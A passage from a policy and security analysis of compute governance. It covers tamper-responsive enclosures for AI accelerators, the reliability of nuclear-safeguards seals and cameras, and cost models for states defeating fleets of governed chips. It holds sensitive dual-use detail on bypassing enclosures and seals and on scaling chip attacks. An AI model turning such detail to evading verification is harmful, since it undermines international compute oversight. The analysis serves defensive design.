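Unlike fuses, antifuses start out disconnected, and a high voltage connects them permanently. Petrie and Aarne suggest scattering thousands or millions of them through a chip that works only while they are in the right pattern. If the chip connected them one at a time and each took 10 microseconds, connecting a million would take 10 seconds.

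A voltage pulse from charged capacitors is easier to add to existing accelerators because it doesn't require changes to the main die. The reactive film would be nanothermite, which burns very hot when a small electrical pulse ignites it. Data can survive on a badly damaged chip, as the wrecked airbag controller showed, so a design that has to stop both attackers should erase the keys as well as destroy the circuits.

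Explosives can fail to destroy a chip. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes eight tests of small explosive charges on Nvidia's P100, a data-centre chip from 2016. The charges destroyed the chip in four tests, knocked it loose in one, and left it intact or had no clear effect in three. The speaker concluded that a well-placed charge works. The tests didn't include a tamper sensor, and the speaker still had to develop a container that people could ship and handle without an explosives licence. A state might also refuse to let a rival's engineers install explosives in its data centres.

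If the attacker is covert, the response to tampering should also alert the other side. Petrie and Aarne propose that every accelerator regularly send a message that all is well, and that inspectors investigate any accelerator that stops sending it.

### Reacting quickly, with or without power

A tool moving at one metre a second crosses a one-centimetre gap in 10 milliseconds. Active sensors that respond within about a millisecond could react before it gets across. The radio system probably couldn't, because each reading took about 250 milliseconds and the researchers averaged ten of them, for a total of 2.5 seconds. That may be fast enough against someone who drills slowly to avoid damage, but an attacker who knows about the delay can move faster.

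An attacker may be able to block the response without reaching the accelerator, by cutting the wire to the capacitors or disabling the circuit that triggers them. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend several independent sensors, each able to trigger the response alone. The trigger must also be fast, or a sudden voltage drop like the one Mitard and colleagues used could stop it from working.

Losing power erases keys held in volatile memory, but it also leaves the enclosure unable to destroy the chip, because that takes stored energy. An owner could put a governed chip on a shelf, wait for the battery to run down and then open the enclosure. To prevent this, the device has to destroy the chip while it still has enough energy, even if the battery is low only because a shipment was delayed.

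Arming the enclosure only after it reaches the data centre could avoid the shipping problem. Someone trustworthy would then have to guard the device on the way, or check on arrival that nobody had opened it. Tamper-evident packaging could help with the check.

### Heat, coolant and cables

Bank modules can sit in a sealed block because they produce little heat. AI chips produce much more. Petrie and Aarne give 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200, and *As AI Data Centers -- on Earth and eventually in Space*, an announcement by the cooling company Frore Systems, gives 1,950 watts for the newer Rubin.

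The simplest place for a mesh is between the chip and its cooling plate, but all the chip's heat would have to pass through it. The temperature difference across a layer is P × t / (k × A), where P is the power, t the thickness, k the material's thermal conductivity and A the area. A plastic film 0.1 millimetres thick, with a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, would add 375 °C to a 1,200-watt chip with two dies of 800 square millimetres each, and the chip would fail long before it got that hot. A silicon layer of the same thickness conducts heat about 600 times better and would add less than 1 °C, not counting the material that bonds it to the chip.

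The alternative is to enclose the cooling plate too, which means letting air or liquid through the wall. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure and whose shape a radio sensor could check. For liquid, removing 1,200 watts from one chip with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 1.7 litres a minute, so a rack of 72 chips needs more than 120 litres a minute. A pipe wide enough for that flow could admit a tool. A closed loop inside the enclosure would avoid this by passing its heat to an outside loop through a solid wall, but it would add another component that can leak or clog.

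Cables also cross the wall, and encryption can protect the data they carry, as in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack. How much traffic needs encrypting depends on where the wall is. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3 percent of its computing power, compared with 11 percent for the traffic to its memory. Dedicated circuits could reduce both figures. The power cable needs its own protection, since the owner could use it to inject voltage faults from outside without disturbing the mesh.

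### A chip, a tray, a rack or a hall

| What the enclosure surrounds | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | An intruder needs fine tools such as an ion beam | All the heat crosses the boundary, and the chipmaker must cooperate |
| A server tray | It can match a standard size, and a breach exposes few chips | Coolant, power and fast cables cross the wall |
| A rack | Links between its chips stay inside | A breach exposes dozens of chips, and some will need repair |
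| A whole hall | Existing hardware and ordinary repairs can continue | Staff work inside, and an openly hostile state can take over |

The need for repairs is a reason to use small enclosures. If 5 percent of accelerators fail each year, a tray of four has a 19 percent annual chance of at least one failure, while a rack of 72 has a 97 percent chance. Opening the rack for each repair would give the owner regular access to the other 71 chips.

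Petrie and Aarne suggest leaving the enclosure shut and including spares. At the same failure rate, a rack would lose about 13 of its 72 chips in four years. Nvidia's racks could tolerate these failures better than Google's because Nvidia connects its chips through central switches. Google arranges its chips in a grid, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

Tray-sized protection has at least one commercial precedent. In HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, the company of that name describes its ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server with Level 4 certification. The certificate shows that the approach can extend beyond a plug-in card, but not that the enclosure could cool a tray of current accelerators.

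At the scale of a hall, protection consists mostly of people and monitoring. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by FAR.AI, proposes security cameras and access controls that third parties can check. Inspectors might also rely on devices that intercept the hall's network traffic, but these must catch almost all communication. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers what else the hall would need in that case. A hall can't disable its chips when soldiers replace the guards, so hall-level protection suits verification better than a lasting limit on use.

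### False alarms

An alarm that destroys hardware must very rarely go off by mistake. If each device averages one false alarm per century, a fleet of 100,000 would have 1,000 a year. Replacing the destroyed chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 million a year.

This may be tolerable, since the same fleet would lose 5,000 chips a year anyway at a 5 percent failure rate. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent to satisfy regulations, and 20 percent with strong political support. Losing 1 percent of the fleet each year for four years falls within the 5 percent limit. One false alarm per device per decade would exceed it, because it would destroy about a third of the fleet in those four years.

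Larger enclosures don't reduce the loss. With one false alarm per rack per century, about 1,400 racks of 72 chips would have only 14 false alarms a year, but each would disable all 72 chips in the rack, so the loss would again be about 1,000 chips a year.

To meet these rates, a sensor that checks every 2.5 seconds can exceed its threshold by chance at most once in about 1.3 billion checks, the number it makes in a century. This is harder with several sensors that can each destroy the chip alone. Ten of them, with one false alarm per century each, would produce 10,000 false alarms a year across the fleet. Requiring two to agree would remove most of these, but an attacker would then have to silence only nine of the ten.

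Testing such a claim also takes many devices. To show with 95 percent confidence that false alarms occur less than once per century per device, a manufacturer would need about 300 device-years without a false alarm, for example 3,600 enclosures running for a month. The ten-day radio test used one server. A month in a laboratory wouldn't reveal the effects of ageing. The estimate also assumes that alarms are independent, but a software fault in the monitor or a cooling failure could set off thousands at once.

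A staged response would limit the damage from false alarms. After a doubtful reading, the device could erase its working keys and stop until an inspector has examined it. It would destroy the accelerator only when several lines break or the wall is clearly open. But the first stage would let attackers find out, without losing a chip, how much disturbance the sensors tolerate. To limit this, the device could count doubtful readings and permit only a few.

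### Prototypes and the state attacker

Work on enclosures for AI hardware has begun, but most of the public evidence consists of descriptions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites Happel's 2026 work on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators, with a link to the website of a company called TamperSec. According to a job advertisement posted by jonathan h, TamperSec's product prevents nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. The advertisement also mentions sensor layers and conductive traces. Published tests of the product are hard to find. Cankaya and colleagues themselves chose to monitor the traffic entering and leaving a whole cluster.

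The most concrete product is a chip-sized enclosure. In November 2026, AMD announced versions of its Versal chips with a sensor die bonded over the whole back (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). The chip won't start if someone has removed the sensor die or tampered with it. This addresses laser and imaging attacks through the back, and a silicon layer could also let an accelerator's heat out.

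AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028, so outsiders have had nothing to test. AMD's highest stated speed for the chips on 8-bit arithmetic is about a fifth of an H100's. It is also unclear whether a laboratory could imitate the signals that indicate to the main chip that its cover is intact. A cheaper method might help existing chips. Researchers had a 16-nanometre AMD chip measure the electrical impedance of its own package. The impedance changed when they exposed the back of the chip by removing parts such as the heat sink.

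Petrie and Aarne concluded in 2025 that states could probably defeat the best enclosures available, but the cost per device was hard to estimate. They had heard rumours of more advanced US government designs. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against state-level attackers as an open problem. Work published since then gives no good reason to change that judgement, because it either lacks public tests or was tested against needles rather than the attacks a state laboratory could mount.

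The labour and hardware an attacker would use up per device are unknown, and they matter more for enclosures than for most defences in this field. A state with spare devices to ruin would probably find a way to defeat the enclosure eventually. If that still took days of skilled work per enclosure, or destroyed a third of the accelerators, the enclosure would provide much of its intended protection. Manufacturers could start to measure these losses by offering prizes, as Raspberry Pi did, for opening an enclosure and leaving a working accelerator inside.

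## How far can seals and cameras be trusted?

Protecting a server with a seal is much cheaper than using an enclosure that can destroy the server. A lock resists or delays entry, while a seal only records that someone got in (Johnston, 2005, *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*). Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent more than a decade looking for ways to beat seals. By his definition, an intruder defeats a seal by reclosing it or replacing it with a counterfeit without the inspector noticing. Cutting the seal off doesn't count, because the next inspector will find it broken or missing.

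A seal needs features that are hard to copy, a record of those features made when it was attached, and an inspector who compares the seal with that record and knows what tampering looks like.

### How inspectors check a seal

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most experience using seals in states that might cheat. Its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. Most are loop seals, in which a wire or optical fibre passes through the lid and body of a container and both ends lock into the seal.

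| Type | What makes each one unique | How an inspector checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Markings and random scratches inside a copper and brass capsule | Examines the wire, cuts it and takes the capsule to headquarters |
| Fibre-optic loop | Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random | Shines light through the loop and compares the pattern with a photograph |
| Electronic | A secret key stored in the seal | Reads a log of when the light in its fibre loop stopped |
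| Reflective particle | Mineral flakes scattered through clear acrylic | Lights the tag and compares the glints with earlier images |

The metal cap seal dates from the 1960s. Its main drawback is that inspectors must remove it and send it to Vienna to confirm its identity, so every check requires a new seal. Fibre-optic seals avoid this problem. *Cobra Sealing System* (Vodrazka and Cermak, 1991) describes almost sixty of them at two Canadian facilities, where inspectors could check them on site and leave them in place. Electronic seals are reusable, so they suit doors that people open often. Reflective-particle tags came from arms control, where inspectors wanted to recognise individual missiles. The tags are easy to apply, but their reader is hard to align.

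### The Los Alamos tests

*New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) summarises attacks by Johnston's team on 244 kinds of seal, from cheap mechanical ones to electronic ones that cost up to 10,000 times as much. About a fifth had some role in nuclear safeguards. The team defeated all 244 with tools and supplies that almost anyone could get.

| Fastest attack on each seal | Mean | Median |
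|---|---|---|
| Time to carry it out | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same kind | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to think of it | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

More expensive seals were barely more secure, with each extra dollar in price adding about 0.3 seconds to the time an attack took. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, an earlier Los Alamos study, also reported defeating all 79 seals it examined and found that cost was a poor guide to security.

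These times are for one well-practised person, and becoming proficient often took far longer than devising the attack. The evidence that the attacks would fool an inspector is also uneven. For 14 percent of the team's 393 attacks, people who used or inspected the seals examined attacked ones and couldn't detect the tampering, but only half of those tests were rigorous blind trials. For another 52 percent, a demonstration or briefing convinced the users. For the remaining 34 percent, the team relied on its own judgement.

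Johnston reports that 60 percent of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, and another 27 percent had feasible but harder ones. These percentages count attacks rather than seals, and a seal can still be beaten if one attack remains unblocked. Some countermeasures were small changes to the seal, but more often they changed how people installed and inspected it.

Procedure matters this much because defeating a seal mostly means fooling a person. A counterfeit usually has to match only what the inspector looks at. An attacker can also weaken a seal before it is installed, alter the recorded serial number, tamper with the reader, or get someone to attach the seal before the door is properly shut. Better materials stop few of these attacks. Johnston recommends training inspectors on samples of attacked seals, so they look for the most likely attacks instead of just checking that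 a seal is present.

His team also identified a design flaw common to conventional seals. They have to keep evidence of an intrusion until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide or erase it. The team's prototypes instead stored information showing that nobody had opened them and erased it when opened, so an intruder would have to recreate the lost information rather than hide evidence. An enclosure that derives a key from its own undamaged walls uses the same principle.

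### Newer seals

The IAEA is now replacing the metal cap with an aluminium and polycarbonate seal that has unique patterns etched into its parts. According to the IAEA, an inspector can verify the seal on the spot with a handheld reader, which also records who attached and checked it, where and when. This fixes part of the procedure as well as the hardware, but inspectors then have to keep the host from getting access to the reader.

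The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that a new electronic seal was in use at eight facilities in four states, and that engineers had finished designing a wireless version. At five facilities, a laser curtain detects anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal every cask inside.

Sandia, another US weapons laboratory, has tried a seal that changes colour. It is a clear plastic disc filled with coloured beads soaked in a chemical that turns black in air (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024, *Puck Passive Loop Seal*). The random arrangement of the beads identifies the seal, and drilling into the disc or pulling out the wire lets in air. The discs survived drops from three metres and still reacted to drilling after several days in heat or cold.

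One of 83 discs turned black before use, and four more did when the researchers inserted the wire. An installer could discard those. Ageing was a worse problem. Discs with the rubbery plugs that admit the wire darkened within three to four months at room temperature, enough for an inspector to suspect tampering. At 55 °C they darkened within days, which would be a drawback behind a rack of hot chips. Drilling in ordinary air is also a crude test, because a state could try to open a disc in an air-free glovebox, as Sandia does to assemble them.

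White and colleagues recommend periodically replacing both individual seals and seal designs, because the longer either is in use, the more time an attacker has to plan. Public tests of the new IAEA seals by a team like Johnston's are hard to find, so the new seals' advantage over those of 2006 is plausible but unmeasured.

### Cameras and continuity of knowledge

Seals and cameras let nuclear inspectors avoid counting and measuring the same material again at every visit. If they show that nobody has touched the material since it was last measured, that measurement still holds. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge, and in 2023 the IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras to preserve it.

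A safeguards camera signs its pictures with a secret key to prove that they are genuine, and its housing may contain optical fibres that break if someone cuts into it. It has the same weakness as a governed chip, because its signing key is kept in a building that the suspect controls. A suspect who extracted the key could sign fake pictures. The suspect could also put a false scene in front of the lens without tampering with the camera.

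Overlapping views make both tricks harder. If two cameras watch the same aisle from different ends and each can see the other, a forger has to produce two false recordings that agree. Overlap also helps when one camera fails. The IAEA reports that its field systems work more than 99.9 percent of the time they are needed. If that meant each camera was down for 0.1 percent of the year, it would miss almost nine hours, long enough for dozens of attacks like TEE.fail. Two cameras that failed independently would both be down for only about 32 seconds a year. But an owner who cuts the power can make both fail at once, so each needs its own battery and storage.

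Remote monitoring can preserve continuity when inspectors can't visit, and the IAEA says it did so at facilities in Ukraine during the war. The IAEA lost continuity in Iran. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had gone almost a year without access to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and had lost track of 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran was still refusing access in November.

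After such a gap in monitoring, inspectors have to find and measure everything again. They can still measure uranium. At a data centre, they could count the accelerators and check their keys, but an altered chip may look the same as before. They also couldn't reconstruct what the chips had computed during the gap unless a trustworthy record survived inside them.

A short gap in one safeguard may be less serious if another covers it. If a camera fails for an hour but the seals in its view are intact, inspectors still have some evidence about that hour. The IAEA recently approved a dual system like this for a spent-fuel store in Brazil.

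### What to seal in a data centre

Take a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, four to a tray and 72 to a rack. That makes 25,000 trays in about 1,400 racks.

| Place | What a seal there could reveal | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tray | Access to the chips and circuit board | 25,000 seals, on thin metal boxes with openings for cables and cooling |
| Rack | Removal of a tray | Far fewer seals, but every repair breaks one |
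| Unused cable ports | An undeclared connection to other chips | Many ports, so one cover has to span a whole row |
| Spare store | Removal of chips for practice or substitution | Repair staff need spares every day |

A seal protects only the joint it crosses. An intruder could cut through the side of a tray and patch the hole without touching the seal, so inspectors would have to examine the whole tray.

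Inspecting every tray seal once a year would take almost as much work as the IAEA's worldwide total for 2021. According to the IAEA, that work occupied a core group of about 275 regularly deployed inspectors at more than 1,300 locations. However, a data centre's seals would all be in one building.

Repairs are a bigger problem. At the 5 percent annual failure rate assumed for enclosures, staff will open trays about 14 times a day, not counting faulty pumps, power supplies and cables. The nearest nuclear parallel is a planned Swedish repository for spent fuel, where casks will arrive roughly daily for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* describes handling every seal there as an onerous burden for inspectors. The IAEA lets a facility's operator attach seals or remove them, but not both, because an operator who did both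 could open a container between inspections and reseal it.

A data centre could do most repairs away from the racks. Staff would replace a faulty tray with a sealed spare and take the faulty one, its seal intact, to a workshop where inspectors would watch the repair and attach a new seal. If each repair took two inspectors for an hour, a year's 5,000 repairs would take 10,000 inspector-hours, or about six full-time inspectors. Covering nights and holidays might double that number. This is affordable for one large site, but fifty such sites would need more inspectors than the IAEA has in its core group.

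### A building that the host controls

The host state decides who enters, supplies the electricity and can order an evacuation. It could also build a hidden door or a false floor. Nuclear inspectors guard against such changes by checking during construction that a plant matches its declared design, as the IAEA has been doing at a fuel plant in Japan. The same check would be much harder in a data centre that was already running.

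The host can also refuse to cooperate. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* recounts how Iran notified the IAEA in 2005 before removing the agency's seals at one site, then removed more at another in January 2006. The agency's board held an emergency meeting within days of the first removal and referred Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006. The seals served their purpose of alerting other governments at once, but they didn't stop the enrichment programme. A gap in monitoring caused by a power cut or a fire alarm is harder to interpret, so an agreement would have to say in advance how long a gap may last before inspectors re-examine the chips.

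Hosts would worry that cameras could reveal confidential work by recording a screen, a whiteboard or the layout of a new server. Fast video might also pick up data from the blinking lights on network equipment. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes third-party cameras as part of a system meant to keep models and code private. Still pictures taken every few seconds, showing only doors and the outsides of racks, would probably be enough to catch someone removing a heavy tray.

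The cameras could also keep encrypted pictures on site and send out only a short digital fingerprint of each, which would expose any later change to the picture. Inspectors would then view only the pictures around unexplained events, which software could pick out. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning review of surveillance images at seven Canadian facilities. But an owner who obtained a copy of the software could practise movements that it does not flag.

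### Beating one seal and beating thousands

Petrie and Aarne's case for tamper evidence depends on nobody being able to open many devices undetected. Even an old seal might be good enough for that, since an attacker who can defeat one seal may still make a mistake when defeating thousands.

The Los Alamos figures give this argument less support than one might expect. Ten practised people, each taking 1.4 minutes per seal, could defeat all 25,000 tray seals in about 58 hours with $15,500 of supplies. Inspectors' chances of noticing each defeated seal aren't independent, because if their reader accepts a particular counterfeit, it will accept a thousand copies. If the chances were independent and only 1 percent per seal, inspectors who examined 1,000 defeated seals would miss all of them only about once in 23,000 times.

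Hiding the work around the seals is far harder than resealing a tray. People have to walk the aisles, pull out trays and take chips out of service in front of cameras for weeks or months. The attacker would have to fake all that footage or explain many gaps in it.

Repairs are the weak point, because the cameras would show nothing unusual. If 5 percent of chips fail each year, 56 percent of four-chip trays will need at least one repair within four years. If nobody supervises those repairs, an owner who waits for failures could tamper with more than half the trays without defeating any seals, and could reach the rest by reporting false failures. Supervising the repair workshop would therefore probably add more security than buying better seals.

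The difficulty of tampering with many chips also protects only against cheating that needs many chips. Aarne and Petrie note that secretly training a large model would take many compromised chips, but breaking rules on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) might take only a few. If an owner needs just one tray of chips for one night, the only safeguards are the seal on that tray and the cameras in that aisle.

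## What would it cost, and how long would it take, to defeat a whole fleet?

An owner who needs one tray of chips for one night can use almost any method, however slow. To free 100,000 chips, the owner has to repeat the same job on every chip with a limited number of machines and trained people. Anyone who calls such a fleet tamper-resistant needs an estimate of what freeing it would cost.

An attack that is hard to develop can still be easy to repeat. Tarnovsky's attack on Infineon's chip and Katze's attack on the Tegra X2 both took months to develop, but Tarnovsky then needed hours for each additional chip, and Katze needed almost no work.

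### Research cost and repeat cost

The formula F + c × n, with F for research and c for the work on each of n chips, leaves out ruined chips. If a fraction y of the chips still work afterwards and each ruined chip costs V to replace, the total cost is

F + n[c + (1 − y)V].

If finding the attack takes a time T₀, and each of k machines or workers then needs a time t per chip, the whole job takes

T₀ + nt/k.

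If the owner tries to unlock n chips and a fraction y of the attempts succeed, the owner ends up with yn unlocked chips. Excluding research, each unlocked chip costs [c + (1 − y)V]/y, where c is the cost of the work on each chip attempted and V is the price of a chip. With $2,400 of work per chip, a $30,000 chip and a 90 percent success rate, the cost is $6,000 per unlocked chip. At a 50 percent success rate, it is $34,800, which is more than a new chip costs.

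The right value for V depends on what the chip was doing before the attack. A covert attacker's chips are doing permitted work, so ruining one costs the attacker its full price. But once a provider has stopped issuing licences to a hostile state, the state's locked chips are useless, and ruining one costs it very little. Even if it ruins half of them, it gains the use of the other half. A low success rate is therefore much weaker protection against an open breach than against secret cheating.

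### Three illustrations

The table works through three attacks on 100,000 chips priced at $30,000 each. Most of the inputs are assumptions chosen to show how the model behaves.

| | Circuit edit | Board change | Firmware flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per chip | One day | One hour | Minutes |
| Machines or workers | 50 ion-beam machines | 500 technicians, eight chips a day each | The data centre's own network |
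| Work per chip (c) | $2,400 | $100 | Almost nothing |
| Success rate (y) | 90% | 98% | 99.9% |
| Total cost of the work | $240 million | $10 million | Almost nothing |
| Value of ruined chips | $300 million | $60 million | $3 million |
| Time once the method is ready | 5.5 years | 25 days | Days |

The $2,400 covers 24 hours at about $100 an hour, the rental price for a focused ion beam in Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance*. A fully equipped laboratory costs more. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for chips that make AI models hard to copy, puts rental at $5,000 to $10,000 a day and the equipment at $500,000 to $2 million. At those rates, a state would pay $500 million to $1 billion to rent laboratories for the whole job, or $25 million to $100 million to equip 50 of its own, plus staff and running costs. Even the highest of these sums is well below the $3 billion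 it would cost to replace the fleet.

### Changing the assumptions

The time for the circuit edit is very sensitive to the inputs.

| Change to the circuit edit | Time |
|---|---|
| None (100,000 chips, one day each, 50 machines) | 5.5 years |
| 274 machines | 1 year |
| 500 machines | 200 days |
| One hour per chip | 83 days |
| Only 10,000 chips | 200 days |
| 10,000 edits per chip at ten minutes each | 380 years |

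The last row applies to the distributed security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* if the owner has to edit every block. Defeating the fleet would then take almost four years, even with 5,000 machines.

A practised team may need less than the assumed one day per chip, since technicians could polish and thin chips in batches on cheaper equipment and use the ion beam only for the edit. But the assumed success rate may be far too high. No one has published a test on an accelerator, so the real rate could be close to zero, and extra machines wouldn't raise it.

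The estimate for the board change is less sensitive to the time spent on each chip. Even if each chip took a whole day, 500 technicians would finish in 200 days. For the firmware flaw, the number of chips hardly matters, and almost all the uncertainty is about how long it takes to find the flaw.

### Ratings of attackers and attacks

Security engineers have several ways to rate attackers and attacks, but none was designed to estimate the cost of defeating a fleet. In 1991, IBM proposed three classes of attacker when it launched a security module for banks. Clever outsiders have moderately sophisticated equipment and usually exploit existing weaknesses. Knowledgeable insiders have specialised training and often very good instruments. Funded organisations can assemble teams of specialists and use the most advanced tools. Anderson's chapter calls this scheme a bit dated, because clever outsiders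 now rent the best equipment and university teams have the abilities of funded organisations. A university group that can open one chip a month would therefore belong to the same top class as a state, although only the state could threaten a fleet.

The Common Criteria, an international system for certifying security products, scores attacks by difficulty. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) sets out the European version for security chips. An evaluator awards points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, samples and equipment an attack requires. Equipment points depend mainly on price, with thresholds at €10,000 and €200,000. The evaluator scores the attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it on another chip with written instructions, and adds the two scores. A chip resists attackers of "high" potential only if its easiest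 attack scores at least 31.

Thiebeauld (2015) gives an example in which an attacker extracts an encryption key from a secure chip by statistically analyzing measurements. Finding the attack takes an expert less than a month and scores 17 points. Repeating it takes a moderately skilled person less than a day and scores 9. The total of 26 counts as "moderate" on the current scale. But six of those points are for obtaining closely guarded design information, so for a state that had already stolen the design, the attack would score only 20, two bands lower.

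The next table gives rough scores for the three illustrations, assuming that each needs more than a month of expert research but no inside information.

| Illustration | Finding | Repeating | Total | Rating | Time for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit edit | 16 | 14 | 30 | Moderate | 5.5 years |
| Board change | 13 | 7 | 20 | Basic | 25 days |
| Firmware flaw | 11 | 2 | 13 | None | Days |

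The scale ranks the attacks correctly but greatly understates the gaps between them, because it doesn't factor in how many chips the attacker wants to unlock. It does handle shared secrets sensibly, giving repeat attacks a score of zero if the first one reveals a master key that all the chips use.

Some of ENISA's limits are more realistic for a criminal than for a state. ENISA treats an attack as impractical if finding it uses up 2,000 samples, or fewer for products made in small numbers. A state with 100,000 chips could use up 2,000 of them, worth $60 million, and keep 98 percent of its fleet. Evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, whereas Roche's research on Infineon's chips took two years.

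The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers who might steal a trained model's files into five categories. The highest covers operations comparable to 1,000 leading experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and the support of a state. A billion dollars would pay for any of the three illustrations at the assumed prices, unless the research itself cost several hundred million. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies five similar levels to research ideas. But a thief can copy a stolen model freely, and a person could give away some research ideas in a brief conversation, so these categories don't measure an attacker's capacity to repeat physical work thousands of times.

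Bounties are an unreliable guide to the cost of finding an attack. One winner of Raspberry Pi's $20,000 prizes spent several months on his attack, and researchers may accept less than their time is worth because they also want the publicity. Someone who found a flaw in a governed AI chip could probably sell it to a state for far more than a bounty would pay. An unclaimed prize is weak evidence that a chip is secure, since the most capable attackers may have reasons not to enter.

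### Do invasive attacks scale?

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors mostly exploit weak firmware and faulty licence checks. Well-resourced groups outside government can also measure keys and inject faults, but only on selected chips. States can edit circuits and reverse-engineer whole chips. But he argues that these invasive attacks do not scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a state. He thinks sabotage during design or production is the more serious threat. He gives no figures for tools, labour or ruined chips.

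The model's time estimates support his view more than its cost estimates do. At the assumed prices, editing the whole fleet would cost $540 million, about 18 percent of the chips' value, plus research. But the work might take too long to be useful. Petrie and Aarne expect old accelerators to stay useful for frontier work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new launch. In that time, 50 machines could edit only 49,000 to 71,000 chips.

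Skilled labour is another limit. ENISA notes that only a few experienced experts operate the most advanced tools, and that using an ion beam requires an expert even when the attack is simple and well documented. Running 50 machines day and night takes about 210 full-time operators. Finishing in a year would take about 1,150 operators.

Ruined chips could also make the attack uneconomic. At $2,400 per edit, unlocking chips costs more than buying the same number of unrestricted ones if the success rate is below 54 percent. At $10,000 per edit, the threshold is 67 percent. This comparison matters less to a state that can't buy unrestricted chips at the normal price.

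A state could also reduce the work by using software to guide the beam to the same place on each chip, since chips of the same model have the same layout. It could draw on the laboratories of several chip factories, and it might need only part of the fleet. Ansari notes that fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train it. At 50 chips a day, a state could treat 1,000 chips, or 1 percent of the fleet, in 20 days.

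A state that wants a single device key doesn't have to scale the attack. *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, an assessment of a secure handheld device, estimates that a laboratory with a few million dollars of equipment has a good chance of recovering a key from almost any permanent storage. Once the laboratory has studied a chip design, each further key takes days and costs tens of thousands of dollars. A state could easily afford one key, but at $30,000 each, 100,000 keys would cost as much as the chips themselves, consistent with Ansari's argument.

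Ansari's claim is also limited to invasive attacks, and other physical attacks can be much faster. Ten teams using the memory-bus attack could extract the keys from all the fleet's servers in about 13 days. If an accelerator had the weakness that Buhren and Krachenfels found in AMD's security processor, 1,000 sets of their $42 equipment could defeat 100,000 chips in about three days, plus the time to wire up the boards. His claim is therefore reasonable for circuit edits, especially if the owner has to edit many blocks on each chip, but it does not hold for physical attacks in general.

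### Workshops that repair Nvidia boards

Workshops in China already do work similar to the board change. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, describes about a dozen small companies that repair Nvidia AI chips, mainly H100s, which the United States banned from sale in China in 2022. One company had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before starting on AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 it was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month, and another could repair up to 200.

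Their work includes testing software, finding and repairing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. The larger company has a test room for 256 servers. If each server held eight chips and each test took a day, the company could test 100,000 chips there in seven weeks.

If all dozen companies each repaired 500 chips a month, they would need almost 17 months to repair 100,000, compared with 25 days in the illustration. But their current output depends on how many customers have broken chips, and each fault needs its own diagnosis. Making one identical change to every board should be faster. The larger company also reached its current output within about a year of entering the business, which suggests that a state could expand this workforce fairly quickly. That company charges $1,400 to $2,800 per repair. At those prices, modifying the whole fleet would cost $140 million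 to $280 million, far more than the $10 million assumed in the table but still less than a tenth of the chips' value.

The workshops, like the assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards in 2023, show that China has people who could repeat a board-level attack once someone else had worked it out. They have not shown that they can defeat a governed chip, because the H100 has no licence check for them to remove.

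### What an unlocked chip is worth

Server prices reported by BNN Bloomberg give a rough idea of how much value unlocking a chip could add. In July 2025, a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips cost more than 3 million yuan in China, or about $52,000 per chip. Industry sources expected a server with eight H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with US limits, to cost more than 1 million yuan, or about $17,000 per chip. The difference of about $35,000 suggests how much more buyers would pay for a chip without the limits, although the B200 is also a newer design. If unlocking a chip added that much value, the gain would far exceed the circuit edit's cost of $6,000 per working chip.

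A smuggler has less to gain, because the profit is only part of the sale price. Reliable figures for smugglers' margins are hard to find, but a smuggler who sold a chip for $52,000 and kept 20 percent would make $10,400. If each chip first needed a $2,400 edit that ruined one in ten, the average profit would fall to $2,800 per chip. If the edit ruined one in five, the smuggler would lose money. Moderate tamper resistance could therefore put smugglers out of business while hardly affecting a state. This fits Ansari's recommendation that breaking the controls should cost companies and non-state groups more than complying with them.

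A state may care little about resale value. Tenders show that China's government and military have bought banned Nvidia chips. The value of a military head start depends on what the extra computing power makes possible and how quickly rivals catch up. Convincing estimates of it are hard to find. But the largest military powers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on defence, so they could afford a billion-dollar attack if their leaders expected a decisive advantage.

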